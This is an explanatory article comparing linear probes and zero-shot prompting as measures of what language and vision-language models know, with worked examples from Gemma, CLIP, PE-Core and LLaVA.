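# Linear probing and zero-shot prompting as measures of what a model knows

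## What are linear probing and zero-shot prompting, and what is each meant to measure?

Linear probing and zero-shot prompting are two ways to find out what a trained model knows without changing it. A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train, on examples with known answers, to predict some property of an input from the numbers the model computes internally. In zero-shot prompting, researchers describe the task to the model in words, without worked examples or training on the task, and score its answers. Both are standard tools for studying language models and models that handle images. Their scores for the same model on the same task often differ, sometimes by tens of percentage points.

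In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues tried both methods on Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model, with the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The table gives, for each of six candidate answers, the probability that the model would generate it when asked and its score from a linear probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones.

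| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

When prompted for the bus's manufacturer, Gemma answers BMW, and the correct answer "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 sampled answers. The probe, however, ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones. Whether Gemma knows who built the bus depends on what one takes each method to measure.

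### Layers, representations and frozen models

A neural network turns an input into an output in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before and transforms it into a new list, which is the model's representation of the input at that layer. People who work on language models usually call this representation a hidden state, and people who work on image models call it a feature or an embedding. A language model first splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and every layer computes one hidden state per token.

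At the top sits an output layer. It multiplies the last hidden state $h$ by a matrix $W$ and adds a list of constants $b$, which gives one score, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The model's parameters are the numbers that training sets, which include $W$, $b$ and those in all the other layers. Linear probing and zero-shot prompting both measure a frozen model, meaning one whose parameters stay fixed during the measurement. Fine-tuning changes the parameters by training the model further on the task, so a good score afterwards may reflect something the model learned during fine-tuning.

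### Training a linear probe

Researchers were training classifiers on word embeddings, fixed lists of numbers that stand for words, by 2015, according to the history in Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021). Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached them to the intermediate layers of image classifiers and gave the method its usual form. Their probe computes

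$$\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where $h$ is the representation at some layer and the softmax runs over the labels the researcher cares about. This is the same formula as a language model's output layer. Both are readouts, meaning devices that turn a representation into an answer. The difference is that the model's own training produced the output layer, while the researcher fits the probe's $W$ and $b$ afterwards, for a question of the researcher's choosing. The procedure has four steps.

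1. Run the frozen model on every labelled example and store $h$ at each layer. For text, the researcher also has to pick a token. The last one is a common choice, because in most current language models a token's hidden state can reflect only the text up to that point.
2. Fit $W$ and $b$ on the training examples by minimising the cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log p$ for the correct label. The problem is convex, so there are no inferior local minima for the fitting to get stuck in.
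3. Choose the layer on held-out examples, along with the strength of the regularisation, a penalty on large weights that keeps the probe from memorising its training data.
4. Score the chosen probe on a test set that played no part in the other steps.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong, because someone who tries thirty layers and reports the best test score has partly selected for luck. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) guarded against this in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, which tests whether a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, can tell valid logical conclusions from invalid ones. Their problems came from 30 logical structures. They trained a probe on 29, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each structure, choosing the layer every time from the training structures alone. They chose layer 18 in all 30 rounds. The precaution changed the score by only about 0.001,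 but a researcher can't know that in advance.

The labels can describe the input itself, such as whether a word is a noun, or they can describe an answer. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces knowledge from training data to a model's outputs, labels answers. It pairs each question with one right and one wrong answer, takes the last token's hidden state, and fits a logistic regression (the two-label case of the formula above) to predict which answer is right. Gekhman and colleagues' probe works in much the same way. This kind of probe can only assess answers it is given, so Gekhman and colleagues had to add "Volvo Buses" to the list themselves before the probe could rank it first. The prompted model had to generate the name, which is harder.

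Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers, placed at many points in a model without disturbing it. They asked whether a given part of the model contains "any information about factor ___", which is too broad if taken literally. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they tested. Yet no layer can hold more information about the picture than the layer before it, since it has nothing else to work from. The information instead becomes easier for a linear classifier to use with depth. So, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out, a linear probe that fails does not show that the information is absent. The narrower term "decodable" means that a specified kind of probe can predict the information from a representation better than suitable controls can. One such control is a control task,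 in which the probe has to learn randomly assigned labels.

### Asking in words

Zero-shot prompting uses a prompt template, which is fixed text with a slot in it. The researcher fills the slot, runs the model and scores the result. For a model that matches images with text, the template might be "A photo of a {label}."

The best-known early use of zero-shot prompting to test factual knowledge is LAMA (Language Model Analysis), which Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). They took facts made up of a subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence), and hand-wrote a template for each relation in their two main collections, such as "[S] was born in [O]". The model then ranked about 21,000 vocabulary items for the blank in "Dante was born in ___", and they counted it as knowing the fact if it filled the blank correctly.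 BERT-large, a Google model trained to restore masked words, ranked the right word first for 32.3% of facts from Wikidata and 10.5% of a smaller set about births and deaths. The Wikidata result is less impressive than it looks, because always guessing the most common object for each relation would have scored 22.0%. However, the right word was among BERT-large's top ten about 60% of the time.

Petroni and colleagues argued that these scores are a lower bound on what a model knows, because another template might bring out a fact that the first one missed. Wording can make a score too low in this way, but a score can also be too high. The survey *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes test items that a model can guess from surface form alone, such as "Apple Watch is produced by ___", where the subject's name contains the answer.

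Current language models write whole answers, and there are two main ways to score them. One compares the generated text with the right answer. This is closest to what a user sees, but it mixes knowledge with obedience. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, a model that ignores the requested format gets a wrong mark even if the content is right. The other way skips generation. It takes a list of candidate answers and adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to each candidate's tokens:

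$$\log P(a \mid q) = \sum_i \log P(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

Here $q$ is the prompt and $a_i$ is the $i$-th token of answer $a$. The answer with the highest sum counts as the model's choice. Each extra token can only lower the sum, so short answers have an advantage. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) lists the usual corrections, which are to divide the sum by the number of tokens or bytes, or to subtract the log-probability the same answer would get after an empty prompt. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) uses a variant that takes less compute because it measures only the probability of the correct answer, so it doesn't show whether a wrong answer would have scored higher.

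These choices affect the result even for a single question. The six candidate answers to the Volvo question make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Raw probability ranked the right answer higher in three pairs, and probability corrected for length did so in two. Gekhman and colleagues also showed the model each candidate, asked whether it was correct, and used the probability of the reply "True" as the score. This method ranked five pairs correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

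### Accuracy and AUC

Accuracy is the share of test items that a method gets right. What counts as good accuracy depends on the task. If 90% of the items are negative, a method that labels every item negative is 90% accurate. Accuracy also depends on a cut-off, the score above which the method labels an item positive.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, removes the cut-off. It is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half:

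$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^+ = s^-)$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, whatever the balance of positives and negatives.

A model's zero-shot answers can be no better than chance even when its output scores largely separate valid from invalid conclusions. Villuri and colleagues showed Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, and the model answered YES to every one, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. They also measured the logit margin, which is the output layer's score for YES minus its score for NO. The margin was always positive but tended to be larger when the conclusion was valid, and its AUC was 0.887. A linear probe reached an AUC of 0.964. Comparing the probe's AUC with the 50% accuracy exaggerates how much more information the model's internals hold than its output layer, since the gap between the two AUCs is only 0.077.

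Probes have the same weakness. In the Volvo example, the highest probe score was 0.465, so a cut-off at 0.5 would have rejected all six answers, including the two right ones, even though the probe ranked those two highest. Accuracy still matters, because a person who uses a model to check proofs sees only the YES, and a checker that approves everything is useless however good its AUC.

### Three senses of "knows"

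"The model knows X" can mean at least three things:

- The model answers correctly when asked about X.
- The model ranks the right answer above wrong ones.
- X is decodable from the model's representations.

Scoring the text a model generates from a prompt tests whether it answers correctly. Scoring candidate answers by the probability the model assigns them tests whether it ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. A probe tests whether information can be decoded from the model's internal representations, and if its labels mark which answers are correct, it can rank candidates too. Prompting and probing can therefore be compared directly on ranking. Gekhman and colleagues use ranking to define hidden knowledge as knowledge that a score using internal representations detects but the best score using only the model's outputs does not.

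A model can pass one of these tests and fail the other. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tested models on factual questions using few-shot rather than zero-shot prompts, with three worked examples in each. In a substantial fraction of the failures, the first token of the right answer could be decoded from intermediate hidden states, but the output layer ranked another token first. Ruscio and Thompson then edited the final hidden state to strengthen the right token. In most of the models they studied, this moved the token to first place for most failures, but most of the full answers were still wrong.

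Philosophers' definitions of knowledge require more than any of the three. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) compares research on language models with five definitions from epistemology. One of the least demanding defines knowledge as true belief, but also requires the believer to accept what follows from the belief and nothing that contradicts it. A correct answer in a LAMA-style test shows much less, since a model may complete "The capital of Germany is ___" with Berlin and a paraphrase of the same sentence with Hamburg. Decodability is even further from the everyday sense of "knowledge" because, as Belinkov stresses, a probe can find information that the model doesn't use to produce its output.

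The methods also have different requirements. Probing requires labelled examples and access to the model's internals, which companies that offer a model only through an interface usually don't give. Prompting requires an instruction the model can follow and a model that answers in language. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) studies a robot-control model that doesn't output language, so prompting was not an option. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognise parallel phrasing in sermons. It used both probes and prompts on Meta's open Llama 3 models but could only prompt GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. On a ranking score from 0 to 1, Llama reached 0.93 with probes and 0.17 to 0.18 with prompts, while the two closed models scored about 0.9 with prompts. The probes' 0.93 may reflect little understanding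 of rhetoric, because a score based only on how close together two phrases stood in the text reached 0.98.

Comparing a linear probe with a zero-shot prompt may be unfair, because the probe is trained on labelled examples. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, had Qwen3.8 27B sort the words of a sentence into three levels of spoken emphasis. A linear probe trained on about two million labelled words was right 66.7% of the time, while the prompted model was right 58.6% of the time with no examples and 62.0% with 500 example sentences. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis argue that the labels only calibrate the probe as a measuring instrument and leave the model unchanged. That seems right, but it leaves open how much of the 66.7% comes from the probe itself. They ran the same probe on the model's embedding layer, which encodes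 each word without its context, and it scored 62.9%. More than half of the probe's 8.1-point lead over the zero-shot prompt could therefore come from the probe learning which words speakers usually stress. The remaining 3.8 points are firmer evidence that the model represents emphasis in context.

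## How are the two methods related in a model that matches images with text?

In a model that matches images with text, a zero-shot prompt produces a linear classifier that differs from a linear probe only in where its weights come from. The best-known model of this kind is OpenAI's CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They scored it with both methods on 27 datasets.

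### Two encoders and one shared space

CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, the feature $f$. Image and text features can have different numbers of entries, so CLIP multiplies each feature by a learned matrix, called a projection, that maps it into a shared space. It then rescales the result to length 1, which gives the embedding of the image or text. The difference between the feature and the embedding matters for the comparison of scores below.

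CLIP compares a picture with a text by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. The similarity is 1 if the embeddings point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For embeddings of length 1, it equals the dot product, which is found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results.

Radford and colleagues trained both encoders from scratch on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet, in batches of 32,768 pairs. CLIP's contrastive loss falls as a picture's embedding becomes more similar to that of its own text and less similar to those of the other texts in the batch. So the training task is to find a picture's caption among 32,768 candidates. Zero-shot classification uses the same matching task with captions that the researcher writes. To sort photos of pets by breed, the researcher puts each breed into a template such as "A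 photo of a {label}.", computes the embedding of each text, and chooses the breed whose text embedding is most similar to the photo's.

### A linear classifier made from class names

Write $v$ for the embedding of a picture and $t_c$ for the embedding of the text for class $c$. CLIP's probability for class $c$ is

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s\, v \cdot t_c}}{\sum_k e^{s\, v \cdot t_k}}$$

where $s$ is a scale factor that CLIP learns in training. This is the probe's formula, $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$, with $h = v$, the constants $b$ set to zero, and $s\,t_c$ as the row of $W$ for class $c$. Radford and colleagues point this out themselves, and *A Survey of Low-shot Vision-Language Model Adaptation via Representer Theorem* (2024) puts the two methods in a common linear form. For a probe, a researcher fits $W$ to labelled pictures. For a prompt, the text encoder computes $W$ from the class names. Radford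 and colleagues often averaged the embeddings of several templates, but that still leaves one list of weights per class, so the classifier stays linear.

A toy example with two-dimensional embeddings shows how the two sets of weights can disagree. Suppose "A photo of a cat." has the embedding (1, 0) and "A photo of a dog." has (0, 1). A researcher also has one labelled picture of each animal, with embeddings (0.96, 0.28) for the cat and (0.60, 0.80) for the dog. Fitting a probe to those two pictures, with a penalty on large weights, can give the weights (1.8, −2.6) for cat and (−1.8, 2.6) for dog, with constants of zero. Changing the strength of the penalty would rescale these weights without changing any decision. The researcher then classifies a new picture with the embedding (0.80, 0.60).

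| Picture | Text-derived score: cat | Text-derived score: dog | Probe score: cat | Probe score: dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled cat (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Labelled dog (0.60, 0.80) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| New picture (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.12 | 0.12 |

Both classifiers get the labelled pictures right, but the text-derived weights classify the new picture as a cat and the trained weights classify it as a dog. The text-derived boundary is at 45°, halfway between the two texts, and the probe's boundary is at about 35°, halfway between the two labelled pictures. The new picture is at 37°, so it falls between the two boundaries. The text-derived boundary is misplaced if pictures of dogs generally lie some way from the text about dogs, as the labelled one does, but the probe's boundary is misplaced if the two labelled pictures are not typical.

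In real models the texts lie much further from the pictures than this, because image embeddings and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space. Most of this distance does not harm zero-shot classification. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is*, measured the distance between the text embedding for a class and the average embedding of its pictures, across ten datasets and five models. About 78% of the squared distance was an offset common to all classes. Adding the same vector to every class's weights changes all of a picture's scores by the same amount. In the toy example, adding (−2, 1) to both text-derived weights turns the new picture's scores of 0.80 and 0.60 into −0.20 and −0.40, so cat still has the higher score. (The cancellation is only approximate if one rescales the shifted weights to length 1.) The part of the distance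 that differs between classes can cause errors.

### How many labelled pictures is a class name worth?

Radford and colleagues found in 2021 that zero-shot CLIP, which is prompted without any labelled examples, did as well on average over 20 datasets as a 4-shot probe of CLIP, which is trained on four labelled pictures per class. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photos in 1,000 classes, zero-shot CLIP matched a 16-shot probe, which was trained on 16,000 labelled pictures. Their explanation is that a class name directly specifies the concept the researcher has in mind. A photo of a dog on a beach is as good an example of "beach" as of "dog", so training a probe on that photo alone doesn't establish which one the label refers to.

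The number of labelled pictures per class that a probe needs to match the zero-shot score varies widely around the average of four. Radford and colleagues estimated this number for each dataset by interpolating between probes trained on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and all available examples. The estimates ranged from under 1 to 184, with a median of 5.4 and a mean of 20.8. They were under 1 for Flowers102 (102 kinds of flower) and EuroSAT (satellite images of ten kinds of land use), where a probe trained on one labelled picture per class did better than zero-shot prompting with the class names.

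Later work gives similar averages. *CLIP's Visual Embedding Projector is a Few-shot Cornucopia* (2024) lists scores for CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder on 11 datasets. Zero-shot prompting averaged 58.9%, while the plain linear probe averaged 56.7% with four pictures per class and 64.7% with eight. For a stronger CLIP model, ViT-B/16, the probe overtook zero-shot prompting between two and four pictures per class, according to scores that Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues collected in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026).

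These equivalents depend on the probe as well as the prompt. A plain probe learns about the classes only from the labelled pictures, and a better way of fitting it lowers the number of pictures it needs, as the hybrid methods below show. The claim that a class name is worth four pictures therefore partly reflects how poorly a plain probe does with three.

### The full probe as a ceiling

Radford and colleagues report that on most datasets, zero-shot prompting scored 10 to 25 points below a probe trained on all the available labels. It came within 3 points of the probe on only five datasets, which were STL10, CIFAR-10, Food101, Oxford Pets and Caltech101. These contain images of everyday objects, animals or food, and both methods scored above 90% on all five. The table gives a selection of scores for ViT-L/14, one of the largest CLIP models.

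| Dataset | What the model has to recognise | Zero-shot | Full probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Pets | breeds of cat and dog | 93.5 | 95.1 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ten common objects and animals | 96.2 | 98.0 | 1.8 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 classes of object | 75.3 | 83.9 | 8.6 |
| Flowers102 | kinds of flower | 78.7 | 99.2 | 20.5 |
| FGVC Aircraft | models of aircraft | 36.1 | 69.4 | 33.3 |
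| EuroSAT | land use from satellite images | 59.9 | 98.2 | 38.3 |
| KITTI | distance to the nearest car | 23.1 | 64.7 | 41.6 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 50.3 | 92.5 | 42.2 |

"10 to 25 points" slightly understates how far zero-shot prompting trails linear probing. For ViT-L/14, 11 of the 27 differences are in that range and eight are larger.

The two scores have a correlation of 0.82 across datasets, so the prompt tends to do well on datasets where the probe does. The probe is therefore a fair guide to which tasks will be easy for a prompt, but not to how large the gap between the two scores will be. The probe scores higher on EuroSAT than on Oxford Pets, yet the prompt scores 34 points lower on EuroSAT than on Oxford Pets. The zero-shot score on EuroSAT is a poor measure of the image encoder, whose features separate the ten kinds of land almost perfectly. The score is low because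 the weights that the text encoder computed from the class names were unsuitable for classifying the images.

Radford and colleagues argue that the full probe's score is roughly an upper bound on what zero-shot classification can achieve. A text-derived classifier is one of the many linear classifiers that a researcher could fit to the same features, so the best of them must do at least as well. The argument applies to every wording of the prompt, since changing the wording only produces a different linear classifier.

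The bound holds only under two conditions. First, as Radford and colleagues state, there must be enough labels to find a classifier close to the best one. With few labels the bound fails badly. In the ResNet-50 scores above, the probe trained on one picture per class averaged 36.1%, 22.8 points below zero-shot. Second, the labelled pictures must resemble the test pictures, because the best classifier for one source of images may not be the best for another.

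The other condition is that both classifiers use the same features, and on this point the paper's appendix contains a surprise. For the Vision Transformer models (those with "ViT" in their names), the probe used the feature $f$ from before the projection. Zero-shot classification uses the embedding from after it. Fortunately, the bound survives. If $P$ is the projection matrix, the zero-shot score for class $c$ is

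$$v \cdot t_c = \frac{(P^\top f)\cdot t_c}{\lVert P^\top f\rVert} = \frac{f \cdot (P\,t_c)}{\lVert P^\top f\rVert}$$

The denominator is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which class scores highest. The zero-shot classifier therefore makes the same choices as a linear classifier on $f$ with weights $P\,t_c$, which the probe could have learned. The scores are consistent with this: zero-shot ViT-L/14 scores lower than the full probe on all 27 datasets, and the smallest gap is 0.4 points, on STL10.

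But the mismatch affects how to interpret the gap, because the projection can discard information that a probe on $f$ can use and a text-derived classifier cannot. Some of the 38 points on EuroSAT could come from the projection rather than from badly placed weights. A probe trained on the embeddings would separate the two causes. The ceiling also applies only to linear classifiers, so a non-linear one could exceed it.

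Experiments from 2026 show that a model can have good image features without usable text-derived weights. *CoRe* (2026) describes a model trained both to recognise and to generate images. When this model was trained without the contrastive loss, a linear probe still reached 71.7% on ImageNet, but zero-shot accuracy was close to guessing. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) compared three training objectives using the same data and image encoder. The resulting models' ImageNet probe scores were all between 65.4% and 66.3%, although their zero-shot scores differed. In both cases, ranking the models by zero-shot score would show how well the text side lines up with the image side, but little about what the image features contain.

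### Combining text-derived and trained weights

If class names are a good starting point and labelled pictures are better in the long run, it makes sense to use both. Radford and colleagues tried the obvious method. They fitted a probe but added a penalty for moving away from the text-derived weights $W_0$:

$$\min_W \; \mathrm{cross\text{-}entropy}(W) + \lambda \lVert W - W_0 \rVert^2$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is an ordinary probe. As $\lambda$ grows, $W$ gets closer to $W_0$ and the probe approaches the zero-shot classifier. When Radford and colleagues searched for the best $\lambda$, they often got a value so large that the labelled pictures had almost no influence. They left this problem to future work.

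One possible reason is that a single $\lambda$ treats all classes alike. Some class names may already give good weights that a few odd pictures would spoil, while others may give poor weights that need to change a lot. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues make this objection in *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) and propose CLAP (class-adaptive linear probe), which has a separate penalty for each class and needs no extra labelled data to set it. They also tried starting the fitting at the text-derived weights without restricting how far it could move. Accuracy on the test pictures peaked before the probe had finished fitting the labelled ones, at a point that varied between datasets, and a researcher with only a few labels cannot tell where that point is. *Filtering, Distillation, and Hard Negatives for Vision-Language Pre-Training* (2023) also starts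 from the text-derived weights but limits how far the fitting can move from them, which removed the usual drop in accuracy between zero examples and one.

However, the single penalty can work well. Bensaid and colleagues tried it on a newer model, PE-Core-L, with a strength that falls as the number of labelled pictures rises. They chose one setting for all their datasets by average accuracy on separate validation pictures. With one labelled picture per class, the penalty method reached 87.2%, against 83.8% for zero-shot and 84.7% for CLAP. CLAP was at a disadvantage because it used no validation pictures. Even so, the result suggests that the attempt by Radford and colleagues with CLIP failed because of how they searched for $\lambda$, and not because of the penalty itself. They give too few details of the search to confirm this.

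Adapters leave the text-derived weights alone and change the picture's embedding instead. In *CLIP-Adapter* (2021), Gao, Geng and colleagues trained a small two-layer network $A$ on the labelled pictures and mixed its output with the original embedding:

$$v^* = \alpha A(v) + (1 - \alpha) v$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is zero-shot CLIP. Gao and colleagues reported large gains over zero-shot prompts and plain probes, but they tried several values of $\alpha$ on each dataset and reported the best result, which inflates the gains. An adapter is non-linear, so its score doesn't measure what a linear readout can find.

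Strong few-shot probes keep the classifier linear. The best known, *LP++* (Huang, Shakeri and colleagues, 2024), gives each class the weights $w_c + \alpha_c t_c$, with both $w_c$ and the multiplier $\alpha_c$ fitted to the labelled pictures. The weights can therefore depend more on the name for one class and more on the pictures for another. The table shows average accuracy over the same 11 datasets, using the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, which scored 58.9% zero-shot. All the methods had only a small validation set for choosing their settings.

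| Labelled pictures per class | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain probe | 36.1 | 47.0 | 56.7 | 64.7 | 70.6 |
| CLIP-Adapter | 60.3 | 61.9 | 65.1 | 69.2 | 72.6 |
| LP++ | 63.4 | 66.2 | 69.2 | 72.0 | 74.4 |

With one picture per class, LP++ scores 27 points higher than the plain probe and 4.5 points higher than zero-shot. Both probes use the same model and labelled pictures, so the plain probe scored poorly because it discarded the class names. With 16 pictures per class, LP++ leads the plain probe by only 3.8 points. A few-shot probe can therefore seriously understate what a linear classifier can get out of the features, and the size of the error depends on how the researcher fitted the probe.

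Bensaid and colleagues offer a simple model of why the names fade in importance. Suppose the pictures of a class scatter around a true centre with variance $\sigma^2$, and the text embedding is another noisy reading of that centre, with variance $\tau^2$. Call the ratio of the two variances, $\sigma^2/\tau^2$, $\kappa$. The best estimate of the centre from $n$ pictures with average $\bar{x}_c$ is then a weighted average of the pictures and the name:

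$$\frac{n}{n+\kappa}\,\bar{x}_c \;+\; \frac{\kappa}{n+\kappa}\,t_c$$

So the name counts as exactly $\kappa$ extra pictures. With $n = 0$ the result is the zero-shot classifier, and when $n$ is much larger than $\kappa$ the name has little effect. In the toy example, take $\kappa = 4$ and suppose the averages stay where the two labelled pictures are as more are added. The new picture is still classified as a cat with eight labelled pictures per class, but as a dog with 16.

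The value that gave the best accuracy on validation data was four for CLIP, which agrees with the 4-shot result from 2021. It was eight for PE-Core-L, and one for a model made by attaching a text encoder to a finished image encoder using only 12 million captions. These values are averages over datasets and are a poor guide to any single task, since CLIP's own results ranged from under 1 to 184.

Li and colleagues studied classifiers that mix the text embedding and the average picture in a fixed ratio. Even when they chose the ratio using the test labels, which gave the mixture an unfair advantage, it scored on average 1.9 points below CLAP and 1.5 below LP++. A mixture can only move each class's weights along the line between its text and its average picture, whereas a probe can move them in any direction. In particular, a probe can give less weight to directions in which pictures of the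 same class vary a lot, so labelled pictures contribute more than a better estimate of where each class is centred.

### Has the gap narrowed since 2021?

PE-Core-L belongs to the Perception Encoder family, which Meta released in 2025. Bensaid and colleagues report zero-shot and 16-shot scores, averaged over 11 datasets, for PE-Core-L, a smaller model in the family, and CLIP. Their probe is a hybrid that also uses the class names.

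| Model | Zero-shot | 16-shot probe | Difference | Share of zero-shot errors that the probe removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 65.3 | 81.4 | 16.1 | 46% |
| PE-Core ViT-B/16 | 79.7 | 88.0 | 8.3 | 41% |
| PE-Core-L | 83.8 | 91.4 | 7.6 | 47% |

The gap has halved in percentage points, and the two ViT-B/16 models show that this isn't just because newer models are bigger. But the gap has barely changed as a share of zero-shot errors. Labelled pictures removed 46% of those errors for CLIP and 41% to 47% for PE-Core. Both scores have risen towards 100%, which leaves less room for a difference.

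The gap to a fully trained probe is probably larger. Radford and colleagues' full-probe scores for CLIP ViT-B/16 average about 86% on these 11 datasets, about 5 points above the 16-shot figure, although the two papers don't use exactly the same test conditions.

Zero-shot classification with class names still does poorly on specialised images. *MIEB* (2025), a benchmark for models that compute image embeddings, gives zero-shot scores for eight models, most of them successors to CLIP. Scores range from 52% to 71% on EuroSAT, from 50% to 68% on German traffic signs, and from 52% to 64% on PatchCamelyon, which asks whether a tissue sample contains a tumour, so guessing gives 50%. In 2021, CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 60%, 50% and 59% on the same three datasets. Bensaid and colleagues' probe of PE-Core-L reached 86% on EuroSAT with one labelled image per class.

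## How far apart are the scores when models answer questions about images?

On questions about images, a linear probe can score almost 60 points higher than the written answers of a vision-language model (VLM), a model that takes images and text and responds in text. On other tasks the two nearly tie, and on a few the written answers score higher.

### How a VLM is assembled

Most VLMs have three parts. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023, is a typical example.

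1. An image encoder divides the picture into patches and computes a feature for each. LLaVA uses CLIP-L, a version of CLIP's ViT-L/14 that takes pictures of 336 by 336 pixels and divides them into 576 patches.
2. A projection turns each patch feature into a list of numbers that the language model can process like a token. In LLaVA it is a small two-layer network.
3. A language model processes the 576 image tokens along with the tokens of the question, and writes the answer. LLaVA's is Vicuna-7B.

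A researcher can attach a probe after the encoder, after the projection, or at any layer of the language model. Inside the language model, the researcher must also choose whether to probe the hidden states of the image tokens, the last prompt token, or the answer tokens. This choice of tokens can greatly change the result.

LLaVA keeps CLIP's image encoder but replaces its text encoder with a language model, which produces the answer. CLIP's zero-shot classifier could not beat the full probe because both are linear. A VLM can beat a linear probe of its image encoder because its answer is a non-linear function of all 576 patch features and the question.

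### Six scores on ImageNet

In *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) measured LLaVA-1.5-7B and its encoder on ImageNet in several ways.

| Measurement | Accuracy | Limited to the 1,000 class names? | Trained on labelled ImageNet photos? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, text it writes | 22.8 | no | no |
| LLaVA, probability of each class name | 35.3 | yes | no |
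| LLaVA, the same with guidance | 47.6 | yes | no |
| LLaVA, linear probe on the last layer | 77.1 | yes | yes |
| CLIP-L, zero-shot | 74.8 | yes | no |
| CLIP-L, trained linear classifier | 85.2 | yes | yes |

For the first score, the prompt was "What type of object is in this photo?" and an answer counted as correct if it contained the class name. The prompt didn't include the list of classes, which was too long for LLaVA's context. A true answer such as "dog" for a beagle therefore counted as wrong. Accepting synonyms for the class names raised the score only to 24.6%.

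The second score doesn't require the model to guess which name the benchmark uses. Zhang and colleagues computed the probability of every class name after the prompt, averaged over the name's tokens, and took the highest. This added 12.5 points.

Guidance then corrects for names that are probable whatever the picture shows. The score for class $c$ becomes

$$t\,P(c \mid \text{image, prompt}) + (1-t)\,P(c \mid \text{prompt})$$

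With $t$ above 1, this subtracts part of the probability that the name would have without the picture. Suppose "mushroom" has a probability of 0.020 with the picture and 0.012 without it, while "agaric", a kind of mushroom, has 0.016 and 0.001. Without guidance, the answer is "mushroom". At $t = 2$, "mushroom" scores 0.028 and "agaric" scores 0.031, so the answer becomes "agaric". Guidance added another 12.3 points. Zhang and colleagues used a random 1,000 pictures for these two measurements because scoring 1,000 names per picture is slow, which leaves a margin of error of about three points either way.

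Better scoring closes less than half of the 54-point gap between the written answer and the probe. The probe raises the score from 47.6% to 77.1%, but it both uses hidden states instead of the output layer and learns from 1.28 million labelled photos. These scores alone can't show how much each change contributes.

CLIP-L's zero-shot score gives a fairer comparison because it uses the class names but no ImageNet labels. It is 27 points above LLaVA's best score without labels, even though both models have the same image encoder. The gap remains when LLaVA's prompt includes the class names. With 100 randomly chosen names, always including the right one, LLaVA scored 46.6% and CLIP-L 92.7%. With only two names, the scores were 94.3% and 99.8%, so LLaVA made more than 20 times as many errors.

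Zhang and colleagues also trained LLaVA to write the right class name, using the same labelled photos as the linear classifier. They trained only the projection, leaving the encoder and language model frozen. LLaVA then named 85.7% of the photos correctly, about the same as the 85.2% for the linear classifier on CLIP-L. Writing an answer is therefore not in itself a worse way to classify pictures. Before this training, the language model did not reliably produce the right name from the image tokens.

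Zhang and colleagues attribute this to too little training data that pairs pictures with class names. LLaVA was right on 82.7% of photos from classes whose names occur more than 10,000 times in its training data, and on 3.0% from classes whose names occur fewer than ten times. The rank correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.76 for LLaVA and about zero for CLIP-L. Frequency could affect accuracy in a second way, because people seldom use rare names for the object. But further training on captions that merely mentioned the class also raised accuracy on 102 kinds of flower, from 5.9% to 92.0%, which supports the training-data explanation.

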